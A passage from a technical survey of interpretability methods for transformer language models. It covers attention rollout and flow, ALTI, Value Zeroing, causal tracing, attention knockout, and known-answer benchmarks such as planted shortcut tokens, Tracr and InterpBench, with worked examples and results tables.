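$$R = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\ 0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.80 & 0.20\\ 0.45 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

The comma's weight on "terrible" in the last layer is only 0.2, but rollout gives "terrible" a share of 0.45. Most of that share (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) reached the comma in layer 1 and stayed there. The rest (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) stayed at "terrible" in layer 1 and moved to the comma in layer 2.

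Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from a word to a position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow from "terrible" to the comma is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The flow from the comma to itself is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. These are maximums, so they needn't sum to 1.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite a proof that attention flow scores are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total fairly among contributors. Raw attention weights lack this property. But the paper also notes that Shapley values from a simplified game describe the real model only as well as the game does. For attention flow, the total being divided is the flow through a network of attention weights, not the model's output.

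### What rollout assumes

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a guess, and changing it can change the ranking. In the example, rollout with an equal split ranks the comma above "terrible", 0.55 to 0.45. If we leave out the residual connection, "terrible" gets 0.80 and ranks first. If we assume that attention supplies only a tenth of each new representation, "terrible" gets 0.10. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) criticises the equal split and cites evidence that attention has a small impact in BERT compared with the residual connection.

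Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers and the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so it doesn't depend on what the model does with the information. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same scores whichever class we want to explain. In models like GPT-2, where positions can only attend backwards, early words have more routes to the output. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both their methods will favour those words unless we correct for this.

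In deep models there is another difficulty. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure how different the rows of a rollout table are with the Dobrushin coefficient:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

It is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when at least two rows have nothing in common. In the example it is 0.5 for layer 1, 0.7 for layer 2, and 0.35 for the two together. Repeating this pair of layers six times would reduce it to about 0.002. The rows of the rollout table would then be nearly identical, and we couldn't use them to find where the information from "terrible" had gone.

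Biccari and colleagues found that the rows did become more alike with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements. Multiplying the tables tends to produce this convergence by itself, so they don't take it as evidence that a model has learned anything. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads, and say it is not a faithful explanation of the whole model.

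### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

As attention sinks show, a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted vector. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that a head supplies from position $j$, after its value and output transformations, then position $i$ receives

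$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j) \rVert$$

For example, a full stop with a weight of 0.65 and a vector of length 0.1 scores 0.065, while a noun with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 scores 0.2. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which tests weights corrected in this way, summarizes the main finding of 2020 that frequent tokens often receive high weights but have short vectors, so they contribute less than the weights suggest. A heat-map of raw weights will exaggerate the contribution of those tokens.

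In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to the residual connection and the rescaling that follows it. This gives, for each position $j$, a vector $T_i(x_j)$ that represents its whole contribution to the attention block's output at $i$. Ferrando and colleagues kept these vectors but replaced the length with a different measure. Their method, ALTI, scores a contribution by how close it is to the output $y_i$:

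$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

The subscript 1 means we add up the absolute differences in all the vector's components. ALTI then multiplies the tables of $c_{ij}$ through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. Ferrando and colleagues made the change because length ignores direction, and because a few components of a transformer's vectors are so large that they dominate the usual measure of length.

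The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose three tokens contribute single numbers, 3, -3 and 1, which add up to 1:

| Contribution | Length | Share under ALTI | Sum without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | -2 |
| -3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

ALTI gives the third token all the credit because its contribution equals the result. Ranking by length puts it last because removing it changes the sum least. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. ALTI measures how closely a token's contribution matches the result, while length measures how much the sum changes without it, and these can differ when contributions cancel.

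In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues ran tests on BERT using the comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures described earlier, which remove words from the input or keep only the top-ranked ones. The SST-2 and IMDB datasets contain film reviews. In the agreement task, BERT fills in a missing verb as singular or plural. GlobEnc combines rollout with Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths.

| Method | SST-2, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDB, compr. | IMDB, suff. | Agreement, compr. | Agreement, suff. |
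|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so ALTI did best and rollout worst throughout. Taking the vectors into account clearly helped find words whose removal changes the output. ALTI's rankings also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models trained from different starting points. That is weaker evidence, because the ten models may have used different words. Like rollout, ALTI stops before the classifier, so it can't explain why the model preferred one class to another.

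### Setting one value vector to zero

All the methods so far omit most or all of the feed-forward part of each layer. Value Zeroing, the method proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), includes it by running the layer twice. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, we first compute the layer's normal output $\tilde{x}_i$. Then we set $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, keep all the attention weights, and compute the output again. The score is the cosine distance between the two:

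$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\left(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

Value Zeroing is an erasure within one layer. Removing the whole representation at $j$ would also remove its key, which would change the attention weights on the other positions. Unlike Serrano and Smith's erasures, Value Zeroing doesn't renormalise the other weights, so an attention sink gets a score near zero, as it should. For other tokens, a value of zero may be off-distribution.

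The 2023 tests used grammatical sentences in which one cue word determines a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [masked] not disgust Anne", for example, the cue word "pictures" makes the answer "do" rather than "does". Raw attention weights identified the cue words in BERT worse than random scores did. Value Zeroing identified them better than the other methods that measure mixing between tokens.

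These are two further results for BERT after fine-tuning on the task. The middle column compares layers, showing whether a method gave the cue more weight in the layers where a probe could best read "singular" or "plural" from the masked position. The last column compares words using blank-out, which replaces one input word at a time with an "unknown" token and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls.

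| Method | Correlation with probe success | Correlation with blank-out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.08 | -0.07 |
| Vector length (2020 version) | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| ALTI | -0.12 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The last column combines each method's layers by rollout, so its entry for raw attention is attention rollout itself. Value Zeroing has the best score in both columns, but 0.31 is still a weak correlation. The middle column is also ambiguous, because a probe can read information the model doesn't use.

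### Who judges the tracers?

Abnar and Zuidema also used blank-out to test rollout in 2020, again on singular and plural verbs, and got a very different result. In a six-layer transformer that they trained for the task, rollout correlated with blank-out at 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. The correlations with gradients were 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw weights. In DistilBERT classifying film reviews, however, rollout and gradients correlated at only 0.13. The 0.71 and -0.07 results come from different models, sentences and training, so we can't say which difference is responsible. But rollout's result in one model is clearly a poor guide to how it will do in another.

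A method's rank can also depend on the test, even when the model and inputs stay the same. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods, including rollout, on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. The deletion test removes image patches from the top of a ranking down and records how quickly the model's original response becomes unlikely. The insertion test starts with the patches missing and restores them in the same order. On MMMU, a collection of university-level questions, rollout came second on insertion (0.627, where higher is better) and sixth on deletion (0.444, where lower is better). Its ranks were the same on a harder version of MMMU.

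Input erasure is a reasonable test of which words affect the output, but tracing is meant to find where a word's information went. Suppose a tracing method correctly finds that half of the comma's representation comes from "she", and the classifier ignores that half. Erasing "she" changes nothing, so the method scores worse despite being correct. A method can also score well by predicting the effect of erasing words without finding the right route. And if erasure is the standard, we could erase the words instead of tracing, although tracing takes less compute.

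Gradients are no better as a standard. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to them because gradient methods disagree with each other, as Neely and colleagues had found. It acknowledges that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model, and recommends controlled tasks with strong prior expectations. However, its cue words still only label the input. They show that BERT needed "pictures", but not how much of "pictures" the masked position's representation should contain at layer 5.

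Using rollout to test attention is also somewhat circular. Suppose we used it to carry a label from "terrible" to the comma and then checked whether attention weights ranked the comma highly. We would have placed the label by assuming that attention weights measure the movement of information, which is close to what we wanted to test. Value Zeroing is less circular because it measures changes in vectors, although the weights still help determine those changes.

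### Influence through the model's own text

When a language model reasons in writing, information can also travel through the text it writes. For example, the model may copy a number from the question into a calculation, and the answer may depend on that calculation. If we measure only how the question's words directly influenced the answer, the number may seem to have had little influence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, handle this with a method called CAGE, published in December 2025. They start with any method that scores how much earlier tokens or sentences influenced a later one. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. With these numbers in a table $A$, the total influence over routes of every length is

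$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because text influences only what comes after it. Suppose a prompt contains sentences P1 and P2, and the model writes a reasoning step G and then an answer. G gets 0.9 of its influence from P1 and 0.1 from P2. The answer gets 0.1 from P1, 0.2 from P2 and 0.7 from G. By direct influence alone, P2 is twice as important as P1. Adding the influence that passes through G gives 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 for P1 and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 for P2.

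Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by deleting prompt sentences in ranked order. In all 80 comparisons in their main results, adding the indirect routes made the original output unlikely sooner. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third, a set of arithmetic problems. This consistency is good evidence that indirect routes matter for finding the sentences these outputs depend on.

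They also ran a known-answer test by adding irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems. Their coverage score counts how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, but an explanation that credits irrelevant sentences as much as original ones can also get a perfect score. With three original sentences and two irrelevant ones, the accepted range is 0.17 to 0.5, and equal credit would give each sentence 0.2. CAGE's gain on this test could therefore come partly from spreading credit more evenly.

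Yuan and colleagues use a similar sum for images. In one case, where the evidence was an officer's cap, the relevant patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st by the strongest single route, and 2nd by the sum of all routes. Their insertion and deletion tests keep the original response fixed while removing parts of the input. The scores therefore measure how unlikely each token of that response becomes, not whether the model would have reasoned its way to another answer.

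The main simplifications in both CAGE and rollout are that influence can't be negative, adds up to a fixed total, and is passed on in proportion. Walker and Ewetz accept these simplifications and describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's computation. Neither method can represent the influence of a reasoning step that rules out a possible answer.

### Restoring a representation in a damaged run

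Interventions need fewer assumptions about how influence adds up, because the model itself computes the result. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used activation patching to look for the places where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their version is called causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) sets it out as three runs:

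1. In the clean run, give the model a prompt it completes correctly, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and record its representations and the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", and record the new probability.
3. In the restored run, repeat the corrupted run, but replace the representation at one position and layer with the one from the clean run.

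The effect of that position and layer is the rise in probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run, the effect is 0.40. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer maps where restoring information raises the probability.

The main site in the 2022 experiments was the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject, "Tower" in this example. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of these layers to insert new facts. Edits around layer 18 of 48 carried over best to other wordings of the same fact.

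*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using 501 facts that the model predicted correctly and ten noise samples for each. It found a similar pattern, except that the earliest attention layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token. The paper suggests that GPT-J was combining the parts of the subject's name there.

To separate the effect of attention from that of feed-forward layers, the same work used a severed version of the test, which restores a representation as before but holds the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. If the effect falls from 0.40 to 0.05, for example, most of it depended on feed-forward layers responding to the restored information. Based on this test, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* concludes that attention was not important in carrying facts about the subject.

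Attention and feed-forward layers may play different roles in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than feed-forward layers at the last subject token. Severing these attention layers hardly reduced the measured effect, but blocking their output directly showed that they contributed. With the severing test alone, they would have seemed not to matter. So we can't apply the 2022 findings to current models, and even within one model, which layers seem to matter depends on the intervention.

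### Blocking attention between two positions

Patching shows that a representation holds something useful, but not how the information gets from there to the output. Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the connections with attention knockout. To find out whether the last word of the prompt draws on the subject in certain layers, we can proceed as follows:

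1. Choose the receiving position, the source positions and a range of neighbouring layers.
2. In every head of those layers, set the receiving position's scores for the sources to minus infinity before the softmax. Their attention weights become exactly zero, and the softmax spreads the weight over the positions that remain.
3. Let the model finish its computation, and compare the probability of the answer with the original.

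The range has to cover several layers because the receiving position might otherwise receive the same information one layer earlier or later. This method has the same form as Serrano and Smith's erasure with renormalisation, but it is applied to one receiving position in the middle of a deep model. It tests a narrower claim than theirs because the source representations stay available to every other position.

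Geva and colleagues conclude that the lower layers already contain the facts, and that the feed-forward layers there add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. For example, by the time the model has processed "Tower", the representation at that position may include Paris, iron and France, none of which is in the prompt. This complicates tracing a representation's contents back to words. Rollout would divide the representation into shares of "The", "Eiffel" and "Tower", but the model's parameters added "Paris" when those words occurred together.

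Knockout can miss connections because, as Geva and colleagues point out, information may have passed between the two positions before the blocked layers. It could also travel through a third position, such as "city". A large drop in probability therefore shows that a connection was critical under that intervention, but the model may still have used a connection when blocking it causes only a small drop. Geva and colleagues were looking for critical connections, so this limit affects their main findings less than it would a claim that some connection is unimportant.

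### Different replacements give different maps

In causal tracing we put clean information into a corrupted run. We could equally put corrupted information into a clean run, and the results need not match. Consider a model that has stored the verdict on a film at both "terrible" and the comma:

| How the model uses the two representations | Restore one in a corrupted run | Corrupt one in a clean run |
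|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | The verdict returns | Nothing changes |
| It needs both | Nothing changes | The verdict is lost |

Either experiment alone would show both places to be important in one row and neither in the other. Later layers can also compensate for a representation corrupted in a clean run (self-repair), which hides the effect of the corruption. Anyone who reports that a position "matters" has to say which of the two experiments they ran.

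The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" removes nearly everything about the subject, including the fact that it is a building. Replacing it with "The Colosseum" changes which landmark the text names, but the subject is still a landmark. A position that carries only the information that the subject is a landmark could therefore have a large effect in the noise experiment and none in the swap. With "The Louvre", which is also in Paris, even the position that supplies the city might have no effect. Swapping landmarks also keeps both inputs ordinary, whereas noise three standard deviations wide, as in the GPT-J experiment, produces word vectors that never occurred in training. But the restored run still combines representations from two different texts, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

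Finally, we have to choose an output measure. As with single erasures, the same change in log-odds can be a small or a large change in probability. Raising the log-odds of "Paris" from -4 to -2 adds 0.10 to its probability, while raising them from 0 to 2 adds 0.38. Which position has the largest average effect over many prompts can therefore depend on whether we measure log-odds or probability, even with identical runs.

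### Editing as a check on the location

Meng and colleagues treated their successful edits as confirmation that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. But editing tests whether changing a layer can change the answer, which is a different question from where the original answer came from. If adding some vector to the final representation would turn "Paris" into "Rome", almost any earlier layer could be edited to add that vector through the residual connection, whether or not that layer had supplied "Paris".

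*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), another paper led by Hase, found that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. It notes that a successful edit at the place suggested by tracing does not prove that editing works better where the traced effect is stronger, that this place is necessary, or that it is the best one. An edit can also change answers about other subjects. In Meng and colleagues' own comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J inserted the new fact every time, but almost 90% of the answers about neighbouring subjects became wrong.

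Causal tracing may still correctly locate the information that a model uses to answer, even if the answer is easier to change at a different layer. But these findings remove what looked like independent confirmation of those locations, so we are left judging them by further interventions of the same kind.

### Two explanations that pass the same test

Patching experiments often aim to identify a full mechanism, meaning which parts of the model produce a behaviour and what each part computes. Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism by disabling or swapping everything else in the model and checking whether the behaviour remains. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests.

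This could happen with the model that stores the verdict at both "terrible" and the comma but needs only one of them. One researcher proposes that the verdict reaches the output from "terrible". She disables the route from the comma, the model still answers correctly, and her explanation passes. Another researcher proposes that the verdict comes from the comma, disables the route from "terrible", and gets the same result. Disabling both routes would reveal that each explanation was incomplete, but someone has to think of running that experiment, because a large model has far too many combinations of parts to try them all.

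Two explanations can also include the same components but differ on what those components compute. If every test review contains either "terrible" or "wonderful" but never both, a component that detects "terrible" behaves exactly like one that detects the absence of "wonderful". Swapping the component's output between these reviews can't show which description is correct, but testing a review with neither word can. Better inputs can therefore settle some of these disagreements, though two explanations that pass any fixed set of tests may still differ on the next input.

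### Ground truth, or another measure?

If a question is precise enough, an intervention can answer it without relying on attention weights, rollout or gradients. Suppose we replace the representation at the comma with one from a positive review and keep everything else fixed. If the output changes from "negative" to "positive", the model's output depended on that representation in that setting. We could then check whether the final attention layer had given the comma a high weight. This would be a fairer test of attention than a label on "terrible", because the intervention and the weight both apply to the representation at the comma.

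Interventions measure importance better than tracing does, and with clearer assumptions, but the rankings they produce still depend on the experimenter's choices. We can't treat those rankings as ground truth without first deciding which question they should answer. To find out how often patching identifies the wrong route, we would need models whose internal routes we already knew.

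## Tests built so that the answer is known

Researchers can know in advance what a model has to use if they design the test so that the right answer depends on it. For input words, they can plant a token that decides the label, or pick sentences whose grammar depends on one word. To know which internal components matter, they have to build the model as well.

### A planted token that decides the label

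Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant rules in real datasets for text classification. With film reviews, their simplest version works like this:

1. Add two new tokens, "#0" and "#1", which occur in none of the original reviews.
2. Copy some reviews, insert one of the two tokens at a random place in each copy, and label the copy negative for "#0" and positive for "#1", whatever the review says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
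3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
4. Test both models on new reviews that all contain a planted token.

If the first model gets almost everything right, it has learned the rule. If the second does no better than chance, nothing else in the test reviews reveals the label, so the first model must be using the planted tokens. In 2021 both conditions held for BERT and for recurrent classifiers on three datasets. Models with planted rules averaged over 99.9% accuracy, and those without them got 50%. Planting the rules lowered accuracy on the original texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

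Real classifiers also learn rules that involve several words. BERT models trained on film reviews can rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone means little. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted two harder rules. In one, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if another special token is present. In the other, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and their order decides the label. They also inserted single special tokens into some original texts, without changing the labels, so that models would not treat the altered texts as a different kind of input.

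For the rule with a context token, perfect accuracy does not show that the model learned the full rule. Every text in the test set contains the context token, so a model that used only "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. The tokens scattered over the original texts should make the model more likely to learn the full rule, but only a test on texts with "#0" or "#1" but no context token would show whether it did.

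The main score for an explanation method is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the rule. A method gets one guess for a single-token rule and two for the others. These are the 2021 results for film reviews from IMDB:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent, single token | Recurrent, token in context | Recurrent, ordered pair |
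|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

All four methods find a single planted token in the recurrent model, but that is little evidence of how well they find two. Gradient length, the best method for BERT, is mediocre for the recurrent model. A precision near 0.50 on a two-token rule can mean that the method consistently found one token and ranked the other low.

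Settings matter as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank version of the text, which consists of mask tokens for the BERT results in the table. When padding tokens were used instead, its precision on the single-token rule fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Anyone who had tried only padding tokens would have rejected the method. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but this drop is large.

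Bastings and colleagues did not test attention weights. A low score for attention in BERT or a recurrent model would be ambiguous, as described earlier, but the same protocol would be fair and easy to run on a classifier without an encoder.

### What a correct verb proves

Unlike planted tokens, subject-verb agreement occurs naturally in ordinary text. After "The keys to the old cabinet", a model needs "keys" to reliably choose "are" over "is". But with only two verb forms to choose from, a model that did not use the subject would still be right about half the time.

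Suppose a model uses the subject in a share $u$ of sentences, always correctly, and tosses a fair coin in the rest. Its accuracy is

$$A = u + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

At 90% accuracy, $u$ is 0.8, and one in nine correct answers is a lucky guess. Discarding the wrong answers doesn't remove these guesses. A model biased toward plural verbs would also get every plural sentence right without using the subject.

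We can test whether a model uses a word by comparing its output on two sentences that differ only in that word. If changing "keys" to "key" changes the model's preferred verb from "are" to "is", the model must have used the noun. This is stronger evidence than a correct answer alone.

Natural sentences can also contain the evidence more than once. In "Several of the apples picked from the tree in the backyard are overripe", both "Several" and "apples" call for a plural verb, so a model could use one and ignore the other. Serrano counts both as evidence, and her score measures only how soon a method reaches any of it. An answer key that marked only "apples" would penalise a method for correctly reporting that the model used "Several".

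### ALTI-Logit and LRP on real sentences

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the narrower kind of answer key in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They took about 29,000 real sentences, marked the verb's subject with an automatic parser, and kept only the sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form. Each explanation method had to explain the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms, such as "smile" and "smiles".

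The comparison concerns methods that divide this difference among the input tokens. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI's tracing to the score of a particular output word. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, splitting each score in proportion to what went into it. If a value $z_j$ is a sum of contributions $z_i w_{ij}$, the relevance of input $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

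For example, if contributions of 4 and 2 produced a score of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2.

ALTI-Logit and standard LRP treat attention weights as constants, so they give all the credit to the vectors that the weights multiply. A variant of LRP called AttnLRP gives half the credit to the weights and passes that half back to the queries and keys that produced them. It therefore also credits the words that led the model to attend where it did.

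The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject. A method scores 1 for a sentence if the subject comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
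| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on both GPT-2 models, and AttnLRP performs best on both Llama models. Giving credit to the attention weights helps in Llama and hurts in GPT-2. Arras and colleagues don't know why the effect differs, as the architectures are mostly similar. They left out purely attention-based methods such as rollout, which had done worse in earlier comparisons.

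Arras and colleagues also show that a "known" answer can be wrong. A 2023 benchmark by Ferrando and others marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence for the verb, even when the verb belonged to another clause. In "The teacher says the keys are missing", that would mark "teacher" as the evidence for "are". On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels, and 0.81 after Arras and colleagues corrected them and removed some invalid and trivial sentences.

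### Three language models and three test sets

In 2024, Serrano examined whether it matters which known-answer test someone uses to choose an explanation method. She used Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Only the Mistral model had been trained to follow instructions. She compared two methods that score input tokens and need little compute. One adds up the absolute values of a token's gradient (its L1 norm), and the other multiplies the gradient by the token's input vector.

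Serrano's first test set was the agreement part of BLiMP, a collection of artificial sentences such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes". The plural "senators" is a distractor, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form. The explanations were contrastive. They explained the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, so words that only made the verb more likely in either form should not count. Serrano does not describe removing sentences where a model preferred the wrong verb, so the models may not have used some of the marked evidence.

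BLiMP's sentences are grammatical but odd, so they might have been off-distribution for the models. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is 26 if the model gives each actual token a probability of 1/26, and on BLiMP it ranged from 176 to 946. For a more natural test, Serrano had each model write its own sentences, picked at least 100 per model that were grammatical and contained a distractor, and marked the evidence by hand. She searched the web for a sample of 20 sentences per model and found no exact matches, so the models had probably not memorised them.

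For the third test set, the models wrote sentences that name a book and its protagonist, such as *Great Expectations* and Pip. A model can hardly produce the right name without using the title, so the title's tokens are the evidence for the name. She kept only correct pairs and used each book once per model.

The last three columns give the average fraction of the preceding text that a ranking covers before it reaches any evidence, so lower is better:

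| Model | Test set | Perplexity | Gradient L1 norm | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BLiMP agreement | 176 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | Own agreement sentences | 26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 | Books and protagonists | 17 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | BLiMP agreement | 946 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Own agreement sentences | 43 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
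| Mistral | Books and protagonists | 37 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| OLMo | BLiMP agreement | 515 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | Own agreement sentences | 43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OLMo | Books and protagonists | 38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Based on either agreement test, Serrano would recommend the L1 norm for Llama 2 and Mistral and neither method for OLMo. She correctly concludes that using unnatural test sentences did not change the advice. But for Llama 2, the gap between the two methods shrank from 0.19 to 0.01 on the natural sentences, so they give almost no reason to prefer the L1 norm.

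The book sentences changed the advice. In all three models, the L1 norm did worse than a random order, and gradient × input at best roughly matched the random order. Perplexity can't explain this, because it was slightly lower on the book sentences than on the models' own agreement sentences.

Text length was another possible cause. The text before the verb averaged about 7 to 11 tokens in the agreement tests, compared with 18 to 28 before the protagonist's name. Serrano split each book set into a shorter and a longer half and scored the halves separately. The results were still no better than random, except for gradient × input on Llama 2's longer texts and on OLMo's shorter ones. The L1 norm did not beat a random order in any of the six halves.

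Some of these halves were very small, since a set of 38 sentences leaves only 19 in each half. The dissertation gives the size of Mistral's book set as both 38 sentences and at least 100, so one of these figures presumably belongs to OLMo.

Serrano attributes the change to the kind of evidence, which was grammatical in one case and factual in the other. But it could also be due to a change in method, because for the book sentences she dropped the contrast and explained the probability of the name by itself. Words such as "has" and "as its protagonist" make a name likely, so a faithful explanation of that probability might well rank them above the title. Contrasting "Pip" with another book's hero would have kept the method the same and isolated the title's contribution.

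She recommends testing a method with the kind of evidence one expects to look for in use. This advice holds despite the objection, because a method that passed one test failed another on the same model, whether the cause was the evidence or the missing contrast. She did not test attention weights, so these results don't show how attention would have ranked the same tokens.

### A program compiled into a transformer

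For representations inside a model, the experimenter has to know the mechanism, not just have a label on "keys". In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) write the mechanism themselves. Their compiler, also called Tracr, turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. Operations on one position at a time become feed-forward layers, and those that select positions and average their values become attention heads.

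One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". On the text "x a c x", the compiled model does this:

| | Position 1: x | Position 2: a | Position 3: c | Position 4: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer writes 1 for "x", otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention layer averages those values so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each quantity has its own dimension in the model's representations, so the experimenter knows what the representation at every position contains after every layer. This was not known for the comma in a film review.

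Another program is built to sort numbers by moving them between positions. Given 3, 1 and 2, the first attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it count how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0 and 1. The second attention layer uses each count as that number's destination, so the first position attends to the second and receives the 1. A method for tracing where information went should recover that route.

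Tracr gives us a model whose mechanism we know, but ranking its inputs by importance also requires a definition of "important". For example, a program might output 1 if the text contains any "x". On "x a x", removing either "x" alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. Even though we know exactly how this model works, we still have to choose whether "important" means necessary on its own. Redundant inputs can therefore be hard to rank because the definition is unsettled, as well as because we don't know how a model works.

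Compiled models are also unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and each quantity has its own dimension, whereas trained models seem to pack many quantities into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the representations. They say that training could in principle produce compiled models, but they don't claim that it does.

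### Training a transformer to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, start from such programs but train new transformers to follow them. The result is a set of 86 small models, each with a known circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce the behaviour. Their training works by swapping:

1. Assign each step of the program to an attention head or feed-forward layer of the new transformer, and leave some heads unassigned.
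2. Run both the program and the transformer on two inputs. In each, replace one step's result on the first input with its result on the second. Train the transformer to give the same output as the altered program.
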